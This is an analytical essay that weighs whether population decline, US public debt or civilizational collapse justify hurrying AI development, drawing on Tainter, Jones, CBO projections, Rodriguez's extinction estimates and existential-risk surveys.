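In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the anthropologist Joseph Tainter gives almost the opposite explanation of collapse. Societies solve problems by becoming more complex, adding officials, soldiers, specialists and rules. People tend to choose the solutions that are most effective and need the fewest resources first, so later ones need more and achieve less, while the earlier ones still need upkeep. For example, a kingdom's first canal might add 50 tonnes of grain to the yearly harvest and its fifth only 8, though each takes 10 tonnes a year to maintain. Eventually the society has little left over for emergencies, and many of its members would be better off without it.

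Tainter's best-known case is Rome. Conquest paid well at first because the Romans seized the treasure of the peoples they defeated. Afterwards the provinces brought in much less, and Rome had to garrison and govern them. Emperors covered the cost by putting less silver in the coins and raising taxes, until some peasants abandoned their land. The theory is hard to test because historians can find rising costs in many societies that survived. The eastern half of the empire faced similar pressures and lasted almost another thousand years. Tainter attributes this partly to the simplification of its army and administration.

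In the city model, societies collapse when an innovation comes too late, but Tainter argues that a society can solve every problem on time and still collapse under the accumulated cost of the solutions. AI could raise or lower that cost. A tax office that used AI to do the same work with half the staff would be cheaper to run, but a government might respond to the cheaper labor by writing twice as many rules. Tainter thinks industrial societies will need a new source of energy to avoid falling returns. His theory supports speeding up technologies that reduce the cost of keeping society running, but not all technologies.

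### Fewer people and fewer ideas

It is easier to measure falling returns in research than in government, because economists can compare the number of researchers with the growth of productivity. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, combines this approach with a shrinking population. His simplest model has three equations:

Y = A^σ N

(dA/dt)/A = αN

N = N₀e^(−ηt)

Y is the economy's total output, A is its stock of ideas, and N is its population, which starts at N₀ and shrinks at the rate η. The constant σ measures how strongly ideas raise output, and α measures how good people are at finding new ones. Income per person, Y/N, depends on the whole stock of ideas because everyone can use the same idea at once, and it equals A^σ. In the second equation, the growth rate of A is proportional to N.

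Ideas and incomes grow at a constant rate forever if the population stays constant, but growth slows in proportion if the population shrinks. Suppose income per person is growing by 1% a year and the population is shrinking by 1% a year. Growth then falls from 1% to 0.99%, then to 0.98%, and continues to fall. It falls fast enough that total future growth is finite, and income levels off at e^(g/η) times its present level, where g is the initial growth rate and η is the rate of population decline. With both rates at 1%, that is about 2.7 times today's income. Living standards stop rising while the population gradually disappears, an outcome Jones calls the Empty Planet.

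That version is optimistic, since it assumes that ideas never get harder to find. A second version replaces the middle equation with

(dA/dt)/A = αN^λ A^(−b)

Here b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find (Jones writes it as β, but it is unrelated to the exponent for cities). If λ is below 1, doubling the number of people less than doubles the rate of discovery, for instance because some of them duplicate each other's work. Jones relies on estimates by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who put b at about 3 when λ is 1, or about 2 when λ is 3/4. With b at 3, once the stock of ideas has doubled, the same number of people produce growth only an eighth as fast. If we set σ to 1, as Jones does for these estimates, income per person levels off at

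(1 + bg/(λη))^(1/b)

times its present level. With b = 3, λ = 1 and both rates at 1%, this is the cube root of 4, or about 1.6. The other pair of estimates gives about 1.9. So people would end up 60% to 90% richer than today, and then progress in living standards would stop.

Jones also finds that a society can wait too long to raise its birth rate. As the stock of ideas grows and the population shrinks, each extra child adds less to future knowledge relative to what people already know. Beyond a certain point, even the policy that is best for families over the long run no longer restores growth. In his main example, this happens when productivity growth falls below 0.1% a year. That is probably a long way off, since growth takes about 165 years to fall from 1% to 0.1% if b = 3, λ = 1 and the population shrinks by half a percent a year.

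### When the population might start to fall

Jones presents his results as a possibility worth studying, not a forecast. But a lasting decline in population now looks more likely than when he wrote. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, conclude that fertility worldwide is probably already below the replacement level of about 2.2 children per woman, at which each generation is just large enough to replace the one before. They find that the fall has been concentrated in low- and middle-income countries. Псковская Лента Новостей's *Рождаемость в мире впервые опустилась ниже уровня воспроизводства населения*, a Russian news report on their study, gives their figures of 0.87 children per woman for Thailand and 1.01 for Colombia. Fertility was in long-term decline in 219 of the 236 countries and territories they studied, with no sign of the decline ending in any of those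 219.

Even so, the population will keep growing for some time, because large generations born earlier are still reaching childbearing age. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick expect it to peak at about 9 billion around 2056 if present trends continue. The United Nations' main projection from 2024 puts the peak at 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The UN also publishes a low-fertility scenario, which Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026) uses to test its energy forecasts. In that scenario, the population peaks at 8.9 billion in 2053 and falls to 7 billion by 2100.

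On this last path, population falls by about half a percent a year on average. At that rate, income per person in Jones's second model levels off at 1.9 to 2.5 times its present level, and half of the growth in knowledge takes 85 to 133 years. Even under a pessimistic population forecast, therefore, growth slows gradually over several generations.

### Other sources of ideas

Several countries' economies have kept growing with fewer workers. Axios' *Where working-age populations are shrinking* (2024) lists Japan, Germany, Spain and China. Economist Writing Every Day's *Which Economies Grow with Shrinking Populations?* explains that total output can rise if productivity per worker rises faster than employment falls. These examples are reassuring about the next few decades, but they don't refute Jones, whose theory concerns a time when population is shrinking across all the countries that produce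 ideas. For now, Japan can still adopt inventions from the rest of the world, however few children its people have.

Jones argues that a shrinking population would not make workers more productive by leaving each of them with more machines and buildings. These wear out by 3% to 5% a year or more, while populations shrink by perhaps 1% at most, so the stock would shrink along with the workforce. Better education could make up for smaller numbers only if each generation gained more than the last from the same years of schooling, indefinitely, and Jones knows of no evidence for that. He takes more seriously the possibility that groups with many children will eventually make up most of the population and reverse the decline.

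Using untapped talent could postpone the problem for a long time. For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* summarizes another of Jones's papers, in which he asks how many gifted researchers the world has missed because China and India were poor and because barriers kept women from becoming inventors. If the share of people who do research quadrupled, the number of researchers would not fall below today's level until the population had shrunk by three-quarters, which would take about 280 years at a decline of half a percent a year. Growth would still slow during that time if ideas kept getting harder to find, but the slowdown would start from a much higher level of research.

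AI could remove the constraint. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones says that once a program can do research, people can run a million copies of it. He adds that if machines can create ideas, slower population growth may not be such a problem. As a rough guide, in his model with b = 3 and λ = 1, total research effort, human and machine together, must grow by 3% a year to keep productivity growing at 1% a year. That means doubling research effort about every 23 years. The number of copies could easily grow that fast, but they would have to be able to do nearly all of the work, or the remaining human tasks, such as running clinical trials, would limit progress.

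This is a good reason to want AI that can do research at some point this century, but a much weaker reason to hurry. The world's population would probably still be growing whether such AI arrived in 2035 or 2045. Earlier AI would make people richer sooner, which matters because growth may slow well before the population peaks as ideas get harder to find. But that is an ordinary economic benefit, and a ten-year delay would not trap the world in Jones's Empty Planet. Wood Mackenzie also expects shrinking workforces to increase the incentive to invest in AI, so companies will have a growing reason to automate without any special push.

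### Stagnation and collapse

Living standards don't collapse in Jones's model. Suppose again that the population shrinks by 1% a year and income per person starts out growing by 1%, with b = 3 and λ = 1. After 140 years the population has fallen by about three-quarters and total output by more than 60%, but the average person is almost 50% richer than today. Total output falls by more than it did in Russia in the 1990s, but entirely because there are fewer people. Taken literally, the model does end in extinction, but at 1% a year the population would take about 2,300 years to fall from 8.3 billion to one, and nobody can sensibly project birth rates that far ahead.

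Living standards would fall if people lost knowledge faster than they created it. Jones mentions Tasmania, where a small, isolated population lost technologies over thousands of years. A world of several billion people with libraries and computers is much less likely to forget how its technology works, although skills passed on mainly through practice could disappear if too few people learn them.

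The city model predicts a collapse, but it depends on an equation that world population no longer follows. Jones's theory has better evidence, but it predicts stagnation. A stagnant world could still be dangerous if it remained exposed to nuclear war or other lasting risks. Government debt would also be difficult to repay, because it does not shrink when the population does.

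## Public debt as a reason to speed up AI

A shrinking population makes a government's debt harder to repay, but Elon Musk thinks the United States will go bankrupt long before its population falls. In his version of the escape argument, only AI and robots can make the economy grow fast enough to carry the debt.

### What Musk claims

In 2025 Musk led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's drive to cut federal spending. In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why he had bothered, since he expected AI and robots to bring double-digit economic growth within a few years. According to Patel's transcript, Musk answered that he wanted to slow the country's bankruptcy to allow time to build the AI and robots.

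Musk has since lost faith in the cuts. Stan reports that in October he said DOGE had shown government cannot cut the deficit. According to TASS's *Only AI, robots can resolve US national debt issue*, he told Tesla's shareholders on December 3 that superintelligent software combined with robotics was "probably the only way out". Kommersant's *Маск: лишь сверхинтеллект и роботы решат проблему долга США* (2026) adds that he wants Tesla to speed up the arrival of an age of abundance.

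Tesla builds robots, so Musk has a commercial interest in this conclusion, though that doesn't make it wrong. In February he argued for delaying the bankruptcy, and by December he wanted to speed up the technology. Either would help AI arrive before the bankruptcy, so a country that can fix its budget has less need to rush AI development.

### How much the United States owes

The federal debt was $40.85 trillion on December 3. That total includes money that one part of the government owes another, so economists usually look at debt held by the public instead. This debt is about 100% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year.

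In the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, the U.S. government took in $5.4 trillion and spent $7.4 trillion, according to Ma's *U.S. debt interest payments hit $3 billion a day and jumped 8%* (2026). Net interest came to $1.05 trillion. WAM's *US fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to $1.99 trillion* (2026) reports that the Treasury put the deficit at 6.2% of GDP. Musk is right that interest now exceeds the defense budget, which CBO's *By the Numbers* (2026) projected at $885 billion for the year.

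The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) makes nonpartisan forecasts for Congress. In February, CBO (2026) projected that debt held by the public would reach 120% of GDP in 2036, above the record of 106% set in 1946. It would reach 175% by 2056, according to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *Seven Key Takeaways from the Congressional Budget Office’s February 25, 2026 Projection* (2026). American Action Forum's *CBO Projects Troubling Long-Term Budget Outlook* gives a deficit of 9.1% of GDP for 2056.

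Those projections already look optimistic. CBO expected the government to pay about 4.1% on ten-year bonds in 2026, but by October the rate was above 5%, Ma reports. If rates stay one percentage point higher than CBO assumed, the debt would reach 222% of GDP in 2056, according to Marketplace's *What happens to the deficit and national debt* (2026).

### The debt equation

A government can go on borrowing forever if its economy grows fast enough. The usual measure of its burden is the debt ratio d, which is debt divided by GDP. From one year to the next it changes as follows:

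d(next year) = d × (1 + i)/(1 + g) + p

Here i is the average interest rate on the debt, and g is the growth rate of GDP in current dollars, including inflation. The primary deficit p is the deficit before interest payments, as a share of GDP. Interest increases the debt, growth shrinks it relative to the economy, and the primary deficit adds new borrowing.

Suppose debt is 100% of GDP, the interest rate is 3.5% and the primary deficit is 3% of GDP. If GDP grows by 4%, the debt-to-GDP ratio rises to 100 × 1.035/1.04 + 3, or about 102.5%. If GDP grows by 7%, the ratio falls to about 99.7%. GDP would have to grow by 6.7% to keep the ratio at 100%.

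These figures are close to the actual ones. In fiscal 2026 the average interest rate was 3.53%, the primary deficit was about 2.9% of GDP, and GDP grew by roughly 6%. Starting from a debt of 99.4% of GDP, the equation gives almost exactly 100%. But only about two points of the GDP growth were real, meaning an increase in output, and the rest was inflation. With no inflation and the same interest rate, the debt would have risen to nearly 104% of GDP.

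Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that 3% real growth would be enough for the country to outgrow its debt problem. With 2% inflation, the economy would then grow by about 5% a year in current dollars, but the debt ratio in the example above would still rise by 1.6 points a year. CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, thinks that stabilizing the debt would take real growth of 5% to 6% at interest rates of 4% to 5%, which he calls "probably not plausible", according to Ma (2026), in *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone*. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, puts the necessary rate at 3.5% to 4% over a decade, as UA.News' *CBO chief estimates US needs 5–6% real GDP growth to stabilize debt* reports. CBO forecasts real growth of 1.8%.

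The growth Musk forecasts would be more than enough. If GDP grew by 12% a year in current dollars and nothing else in the example changed, the debt would fall to about 67% of GDP in ten years. So his arithmetic works if AI brings double-digit growth without changing the interest rate, prices or the primary deficit, but a boom of that size would probably change all three.

### How an AI boom would change interest rates, prices and taxes

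People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today, and businesses that expect a boom want to borrow more. Both push interest rates up. A standard formula in economics, the Ramsey rule, says that

r = ρ + γ × (growth of consumption per person)

where r is the real interest rate and ρ (rho) is people's impatience. Risk aversion, γ (gamma), measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, each extra point of expected growth adds a point to the interest rate. In the example, growth of 12% would then come with an interest rate of 11.5%, and the debt ratio would rise by about 2.5 points a year, just as it did with growth of 4%.

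Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish apply this reasoning to AI in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*. They argue that fear of extinction should also raise rates, since people who expect to die soon have little reason to save.

Real interest rates don't follow growth as closely as the formula implies. Even if a boom raised rates, it would still help for a while, because the government pays the old rate on each bond until it matures. But about a third of the publicly held debt matures within 12 months, Ma reports, so higher rates would soon apply to much of it. Debt also raises rates by itself. Swagel estimates that each additional percentage point of debt-to-GDP adds 0.015 percentage points to long-term rates, so going from 100% to 120% of GDP would add 0.3 points.

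Falling prices could cancel the benefit of growth. Fortune's *Elon Musk says only AI and robotics can solve the ‘insanely high’* (2025) reports that Musk expects AI to cause "significant deflation" because the supply of goods would grow faster than the supply of money. Večernji list's *Elon Musk upozorio* points out that this would increase the real burden of the debt. If real output grew by 10% while prices fell by 8%, GDP in dollars would grow by only 1.2%, and the debt ratio in the example would rise to about 105% in a year. Musk's remedy therefore also depends on the Federal Reserve, which could prevent this by creating more money and, in a world of falling prices, could buy government bonds with that money without much risk of inflation.

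AI could shrink or widen the primary deficit. Federal spending other than interest is about 20% of GDP. If AI made the economy 10% larger, tax revenue grew in proportion and spending did not grow, the deficit would shrink by almost two percentage points of GDP. But Swagel notes that higher wages also raise Social Security payments. Politicians may spend the gains, too. Ma reports that President Trump has called for $5,000 "dividend" checks to Americans if Republicans win the midterm elections, with the deficit already close to $2 trillion.

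Most federal revenue comes from taxes on people's incomes, chiefly wages. An employee earning $80,000 brings the government roughly $20,000 in income and payroll taxes, counting the employer's share. If an AI system does the job for $30,000, the employer saves about $56,000, including its share of payroll tax. If all of that becomes profit, the 21% corporate tax collects about $12,000. If competition forces the company to cut its prices instead, the government collects less. The employee may find another job and keep paying taxes, or may need benefits. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood consider how governments could tax consumption, and eventually capital, as labor's share of income falls.

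Musk also predicts a "universal high income" in a world where work is optional, according to IBTimes UK's *'1,000% Going Bankrupt'* (2026). If the government funded it, paying each of about 340 million Americans even $10,000 a year would cost $3.4 trillion a year, more than 10% of today's GDP. A much richer country could afford that, but it would have to tax the owners of the machines.

### What economists expect from AI

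Economists' estimates are far smaller than Musk's. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), the Penn Wharton Budget Model estimated that AI would make GDP 1.5% larger by 2035 and reduce deficits by about $400 billion over ten years. Applied to CBO's projection for 2036, those gains would lower the debt from 120% of GDP to a little under 118%. The GDP gain amounts to about 0.15 percentage points of extra growth a year. Stabilizing the debt through growth alone would take around two extra points a year by Penn Wharton's estimate and more than three by Swagel's.

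That estimate may well be too low. It starts from the tasks that generative AI could help with in 2025, and AI has improved a lot since. It also has little bearing on machines that could do nearly all human work, the kind Musk has in mind. Still, the AI that economists have modeled is far less capable than the AI that would rescue the budget, and anyone who relies on the second kind is forecasting technology more than public finance.

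### Other ways to deal with the debt

Musk's claim that nothing else can work is arithmetically wrong. In fiscal 2026 the government could have closed the primary deficit by raising 17% more revenue, cutting non-interest spending by 15%, or doing about half of each. With growth and interest rates roughly equal, that would have held the debt ratio steady. If the interest rate were a point above the growth rate, the government would need a primary surplus of about 1% of GDP. Abhi Gupta, an economist at the Budget Lab, told Marketplace that moderate and consistent deficit reduction would be enough to stabilize the debt even in CBO's higher-rate scenario.

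Musk's better argument is that politicians won't bring the debt under control. DOGE's failure is some evidence for that, but DOGE could not raise taxes or rewrite the laws that set Social Security and Medicare benefits. Congress can do both, and it might if bond investors became frightened.

The United States has recovered from a debt this large before. According to IBTimes UK, a long boom, some inflation and relative restraint in spending after 1946 brought debt down to about a quarter of GDP by the mid-1970s. Repeating this would be harder now because the population is older and health care and pensions cost more.

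Inflation is politically the easiest way to reduce the debt burden. A one-time 10% rise in the price level would cut a debt of 100% of GDP to about 91%, at the expense of savers and bondholders. Inflation works less well a second time, because lenders who expect it demand higher interest. A government can also restructure its debt by making its lenders accept smaller or later payments. In 2012 Greece's private bondholders gave up more than half the face value of their bonds.

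The United States borrows in dollars, which it can create, so it is more likely to inflate its debt away than to run out of money to pay it. It could also default by choice if Congress refused to raise the legal limit on borrowing, currently $41.1 trillion, and AI would not help prevent that.

### What a default would do

Argentina stopped paying its lenders in December 2001. The economy shrank by about 11% in 2002, and more than half the population fell below the poverty line, but by 2003 output was growing again at almost 9% a year. Greece's economy shrank for longer, losing about a quarter of its output between 2008 and 2013, and unemployment passed 27%. *The Social Costs of Sovereign Default* (Farah-Yacoub et al., 2022) compares defaulting countries with similar countries that kept paying. Within three years, income per person in the defaulting countries had fallen about 8.5% behind,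 and poverty and infant mortality were worse too. Default doesn't necessarily cause all of this, since governments often default because their economies are already in trouble.

An American default could be worse for the rest of the world than any of these. Banks and pension funds everywhere hold US government bonds as their safest asset, and no country in that position has defaulted in modern times. But a default destroys financial claims and leaves farms, power plants and knowledge intact. A severe one would be an economic collapse, and people would die of poverty and poor medical care, but it would not directly threaten humanity's survival.

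The debt also doesn't create much urgency. Penn Wharton estimated in 2023 that the United States had about 20 years to change course before some form of default became unavoidable, though markets could panic sooner. In the earlier example, waiting five years for an AI boom raises the debt from 100% to about 112.5% of GDP. If the boom then brought growth of 12% at an unchanged interest rate, the debt would fall back below 100% in the third year. If the boom raised interest rates by as much as it raised growth, it would not solve the problem no matter when it came.

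A debt crisis could still endanger humanity indirectly, for example by weakening alliances or bringing reckless leaders to power. Suppose that a severe American crisis has a 30% chance of happening, that it would raise the chance of nuclear war by two percentage points, and that such a war would have a 2% chance of causing extinction. The debt would then add 0.3 × 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.012%, to the risk of extinction, which is about one chance in 8,000. Doubling all three invented figures raises this to about 0.1%. Hurrying AI to escape the debt would improve humanity's chance of survival only if it added less risk of extinction than the debt does.

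## Whether a collapse could end humanity, and how the estimates compare

A debt crisis or the loss of a forest would not kill everyone by itself. To end humanity, it would have to cause famine or war on an enormous scale, states and industry would have to fail on every continent, and the survivors would have to die out or never rebuild. None of these steps follows automatically from the one before, so the whole sequence is much less likely than the crisis that starts it.

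### Where the chain can stop

Economic collapses usually stop well short of mass starvation. Russia lost some 40% of its output in the 1990s without a famine. Famines tend to have a further cause, such as a failed harvest, a war or a government that seizes food. States can survive even terrible famines. The Communist Party stayed in power through the Chinese famine of 1959–61, which killed tens of millions of people.

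Wars and plagues have killed a larger share of humanity without ending civilization. The Second World War killed roughly 75 million people, about 3% of the world's population, yet fifteen years later most of the ruined countries were richer than before the war. The Black Death killed about half the people in Europe. Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher who has studied recovery from global disasters, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the plague may even have improved life for the poorest survivors, because scarce labor let them demand higher wages (Wiblin and Harris 2021, *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*).

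Ecological damage threatens the food supply more directly than debt does. In *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* (2023), Luke Kemp discusses "tipping elements", parts of the climate system that keep changing by themselves once warming passes a threshold. Six of the 16 known elements are likely to pass their thresholds at 1.5–2 °C of warming, including tropical coral reefs and the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica. The ice would take centuries or longer to melt, so people would have time to move cities and farms, though at great expense. Crop failures in several exporting countries at once would be more dangerous, because importers could run short of food within months.

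Nuclear war could skip several of the steps between a crisis and human extinction. Smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and cause a "nuclear winter". In the models Rodriguez relies on, a war between the United States and Russia cools the Northern Hemisphere by 10–30 °C and the Southern Hemisphere by 5–10 °C, and the cold lasts for up to ten years. If an economic or ecological crisis did lead to extinction, the process would probably start with a war of this kind.

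### Survival after enormous losses

Rodriguez (2020) estimated the chance of extinction after such a disaster in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?* By civilizational collapse she means that nearly all of the world's critical systems, including industrial farming, power, water and government, stop working for more than six months. She considers three cases and asks whether humanity would die out within about a generation. Her answers are phrases such as "very unlikely", each of which stands for a range of probabilities. Grilo (2022), in *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes*, lists the ranges:

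| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Below 0.01% |
| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure, nuclear winter | 1–10% |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Wrecked infrastructure, a more severe winter, biological weapons | 10–30% |

She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. The threshold is so low because a few hundred people may be enough to repopulate the Earth. For example, the ten million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago.

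In the 90% case, Rodriguez expects the survivors to live at first on leftover food, which might last one to ten years. One to two billion people already live by subsistence farming, and others could learn from them or from books. During a nuclear winter, people could still fish and probably grow crops in Australia, New Zealand and parts of South America and Africa. She expects hunger and fighting to kill hundreds of millions more people, but thinks the fighting would subside once there was enough food for those who remained.

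Her main reason for optimism is that the survivors would live in many separate groups. If there are n groups and each dies out with probability f, independently of the others, then the chance that all of them die out is

fⁿ

If 800,000 people survive in 80 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out, the chance of extinction is 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45%. If each group has a 90% chance of dying out, which is still very pessimistic, the chance of extinction falls to about 1 in 5,000.

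The calculation depends heavily on the groups' fates being independent, as Rodriguez acknowledges. If there is a 5% chance of something that would kill every group, such as a pathogen that persists in animals all over the world, the chance of extinction is at least 5% no matter how many groups there are. The survivors might also all end up in one region, where a single drought or epidemic could reach them all. So the formula mostly shows that local bad luck won't wipe out a scattered population, and it gives little information about how likely a common threat is.

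Rodriguez thinks that if the death of half the population did cause a collapse, violence and hunger would reduce the 4 billion survivors to between 10 and 100 million. Readers of her post disagreed in both directions. One thought her estimate far too pessimistic, because half as many people need half as much food, the survivors could keep the best farms and power plants and abandon the rest, and farming makes up only about 5% of the world economy. Another replied that workers might stay home for fear of infection, and that desperate people might hunt edible animals to extinction. Rodriguez and the first commenter differ enormously on how many people would die, but neither expects humanity to go extinct.

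Rodriguez doubts that people who can barely feed themselves could launch nuclear missiles. A commenter's more worrying objection is that survivors might regain the use of such weapons before they rebuilt treaties, chains of command or a balance of power, so a partial collapse might be more dangerous than a complete one. Another commenter thought that most of the extinction risk from war lies in a future with millions of nuclear weapons, varied biological arsenals and billions of drones that hunt down survivors. If that is right, the danger of a collapse depends partly on which technologies exist when it happens.

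Rodriguez calls her analysis a first step. She spent one or two hours considering conflict in each of the first two cases, and less on parts of the third. Her ranges are thoughtful guesses, and the one for the 99.99% case could easily be too low.

### Whether the survivors would rebuild

A collapse that some people survive would still be an existential catastrophe if they never recovered. Rodriguez told Wiblin that a return to modern technology might take a couple of thousand years at most. The remaining danger is that an asteroid, a supervolcano or another natural disaster strikes in the meantime.

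Toby Ord argues that this danger is small. According to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020), he thinks the natural risk of extinction must be well below 1% a century. *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 2,000 centuries, and at 1% a century the chance of surviving that long would be 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 500 million. One weakness of this argument is that nobody would be here to do the calculation if humanity had died out. But mammal species typically last around a million years, which suggests a risk of about 0.01% a century. At that rate, two thousand years of rebuilding would add a risk of only 0.2%, and even at 0.1% a century it would add 2%.

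In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord also argues that survivors would probably rebuild, because farming and cities arose independently in several parts of the world. They would have better crops than the first farmers had, as well as tools, ruins to study and the knowledge that an industrial society is possible. William MacAskill makes a similar case in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) and thinks recovery is likely even after the loss of 99% of humanity. Rodriguez did her research with MacAskill's guidance, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

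Population could recover quickly. At 2.2% a year, the highest global growth rate ever reached, it would make up a 90% loss in about a century. Rodriguez also gives 240 years for a slower recovery at the pace of farming societies, but this implies growth of about 1% a year, and such societies grew far more slowly over most of history. At 0.1% a year, recovery would take 2,300 years. Survivors with plenty of good land should grow faster than that, but recovery within a few centuries is far from certain.

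Depleted fossil fuels are a serious obstacle to industrializing again after a collapse. Farming began many times, but the Industrial Revolution happened only once, and it ran on coal that people could reach with simple tools. Much of the easiest coal and nearly all of the easiest oil is gone. MacAskill counts this as a reason to leave coal in the ground. But survivors could use charcoal and water power, and they would find more refined metal in the ruins of one city than early miners could have dug up in years. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?*, Rodriguez (2022) concluded that people could industrialize again, but perhaps much more slowly than the first time. She now labels that research outdated.

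Survivors might also lose the knowledge they need. Builders went without anything as good as Roman concrete for more than a thousand years, although they could see and touch it. Rodriguez told Wiblin that the world has about 120,000 libraries, but books may rot within years in a humid climate and last for centuries only in a dry one. *W-Risk and the Technological Wavefront* summarizes an essay by Nell Watson, who worries that much present knowledge exists only in people's memories or on media that survivors couldn't read. She recommends storing instructions for several generations of technology, including older, simpler ones, and finding ways to restore the energy supply without much fossil fuel. This would cost very little compared with speeding up all technology, and it would help after any kind of collapse.

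Global warming could make rebuilding harder for much longer than a nuclear winter would. Soot falls out of the atmosphere within about a decade, but warming from carbon dioxide lasts thousands of years. All known farming societies have lived in the unusually stable climate of the past 12,000 years. Farmers could move toward the poles, but fewer crops suit the soils and seasons there.

Rodriguez's remaining long-run worry is that humanity might rebuild, fail to solve the problem that caused the collapse, and collapse again. If humanity has a 90% chance of recovering from each collapse, its chance of recovering from all of five collapses is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

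### Shocks that make each other worse

Kemp and colleagues argue in *Climate Endgame* (2022) that researchers have neglected the worst outcomes of climate change, including those in which one disaster sets off another. For example, a heat wave might ruin harvests in several countries, which then ban food exports. Prices rise, governments fall, and a border dispute that diplomats could have settled becomes a war. Studies that examine each hazard separately would miss most of these knock-on effects.

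Treating two disasters as independent can greatly understate the chance of both if one makes the other more likely. Two independent disasters that each have a 10% chance of happening in a given period have a 1% chance of both happening. If the first makes the second five times as likely, the chance of both rises to 5%.

This is a good reason to think that civilizational collapse is more likely than studies of single hazards suggest, but it is weaker evidence that a collapse would kill everyone. Cascades of this kind spread through trade, finance and alliances, which weaken as societies fall apart. For example, an export ban can't hurt a fishing village that no longer imports anything. Nuclear winter and engineered diseases are exceptions because they don't need a working economy to spread. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review from 2025, stresses how uncertain all such judgments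 are when the events are extremely rare or have never happened.

### What forecasters have said

Many people have estimated the likelihood of these dangers, but *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* warns that some estimates refer to extinction while others refer to civilizational collapse or a lesser catastrophe. Comparing estimates without checking which outcome each one refers to can be seriously misleading.

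The best-known estimates are from *The Precipice*, in which Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 6. He put the risk at 1 in 10 for AI with goals that conflict with ours and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, but only 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. He meant the numbers to show "the right order of magnitude, rather than a more precise probability" (quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*). In *The Precipice revisited* (2024), Ord said that the risk from climate change had fallen, while the invasion of Ukraine and a possible new arms race had raised the risk of nuclear war.

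Ord's three figures for nuclear war and the environment add up to 0.3%. Hurrying AI could remove all of that risk and still reduce the chance of survival, if it raised the risk from AI from 10% to more than about 10.3%. But Ord thinks war between great powers could add a percentage point or more by worsening other dangers, so the three figures may leave out much of the indirect harm.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts on such risks and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions) to predict and debate the risks in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity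 within five years. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left, as Scott Alexander explains in *The Extinction Tournament* (2023).

Alexander observes that Ord's total is about 16 times that of the superforecasters. Part of the gap arises because they answered different questions. Ord's figure includes outcomes in which humanity survives but loses its long-term potential, and it covers a century from 2020, while the tournament's forecasts stopped at 2100.

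Other surveys are older or cover only AI. Wikipedia's *Global catastrophic risk* gives the result of an informal survey at a 2008 conference, which the organizers themselves said to take with a grain of salt. Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and asked about "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Grilo combined public forecasts of how many people various disasters might kill with Rodriguez's chances of extinction. All the figures in this table are past beliefs:

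| Who and when | What they estimated | All causes | AI | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference survey, 2008 | Extinction by 2100 | 19% | 5% | 1% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 17% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | 6% | 3% | 0.55% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | 1% | 0.38% | 0.074% |
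| Grilo, 2022 | Extinction from a disaster this century | 1.8% or 4.3% | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | – | 5–10% | – |

Grilo gives two totals because the public forecasts were inconsistent. The forecast probability of a 95% loss of population from any cause was lower than that of the same loss from AI alone.

More recent individual forecasts are much higher. For example, Christiano gives a roughly 50% chance of an AI takeover if development goes at full speed, and Irving gives a roughly 50% chance of extinction. But both researchers worry a great deal about AI, and no survey in the table is recent enough to show how far their colleagues have moved in the same direction.

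The tournament's experts and superforecasters gave estimates of the risk of extinction from AI that differed by a factor of about eight, and months of debate did little to narrow the gap. The superforecasters' good record is less reassuring on this question than it would be on elections. When the institute later checked the tournament's short-term predictions, it found that superforecasters had given AI about a 2% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts about 9%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated how quickly AI would progress, though this doesn't prove that either was wrong about extinction.

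Medians also don't show how much individuals disagree. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal shows AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years, which range from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

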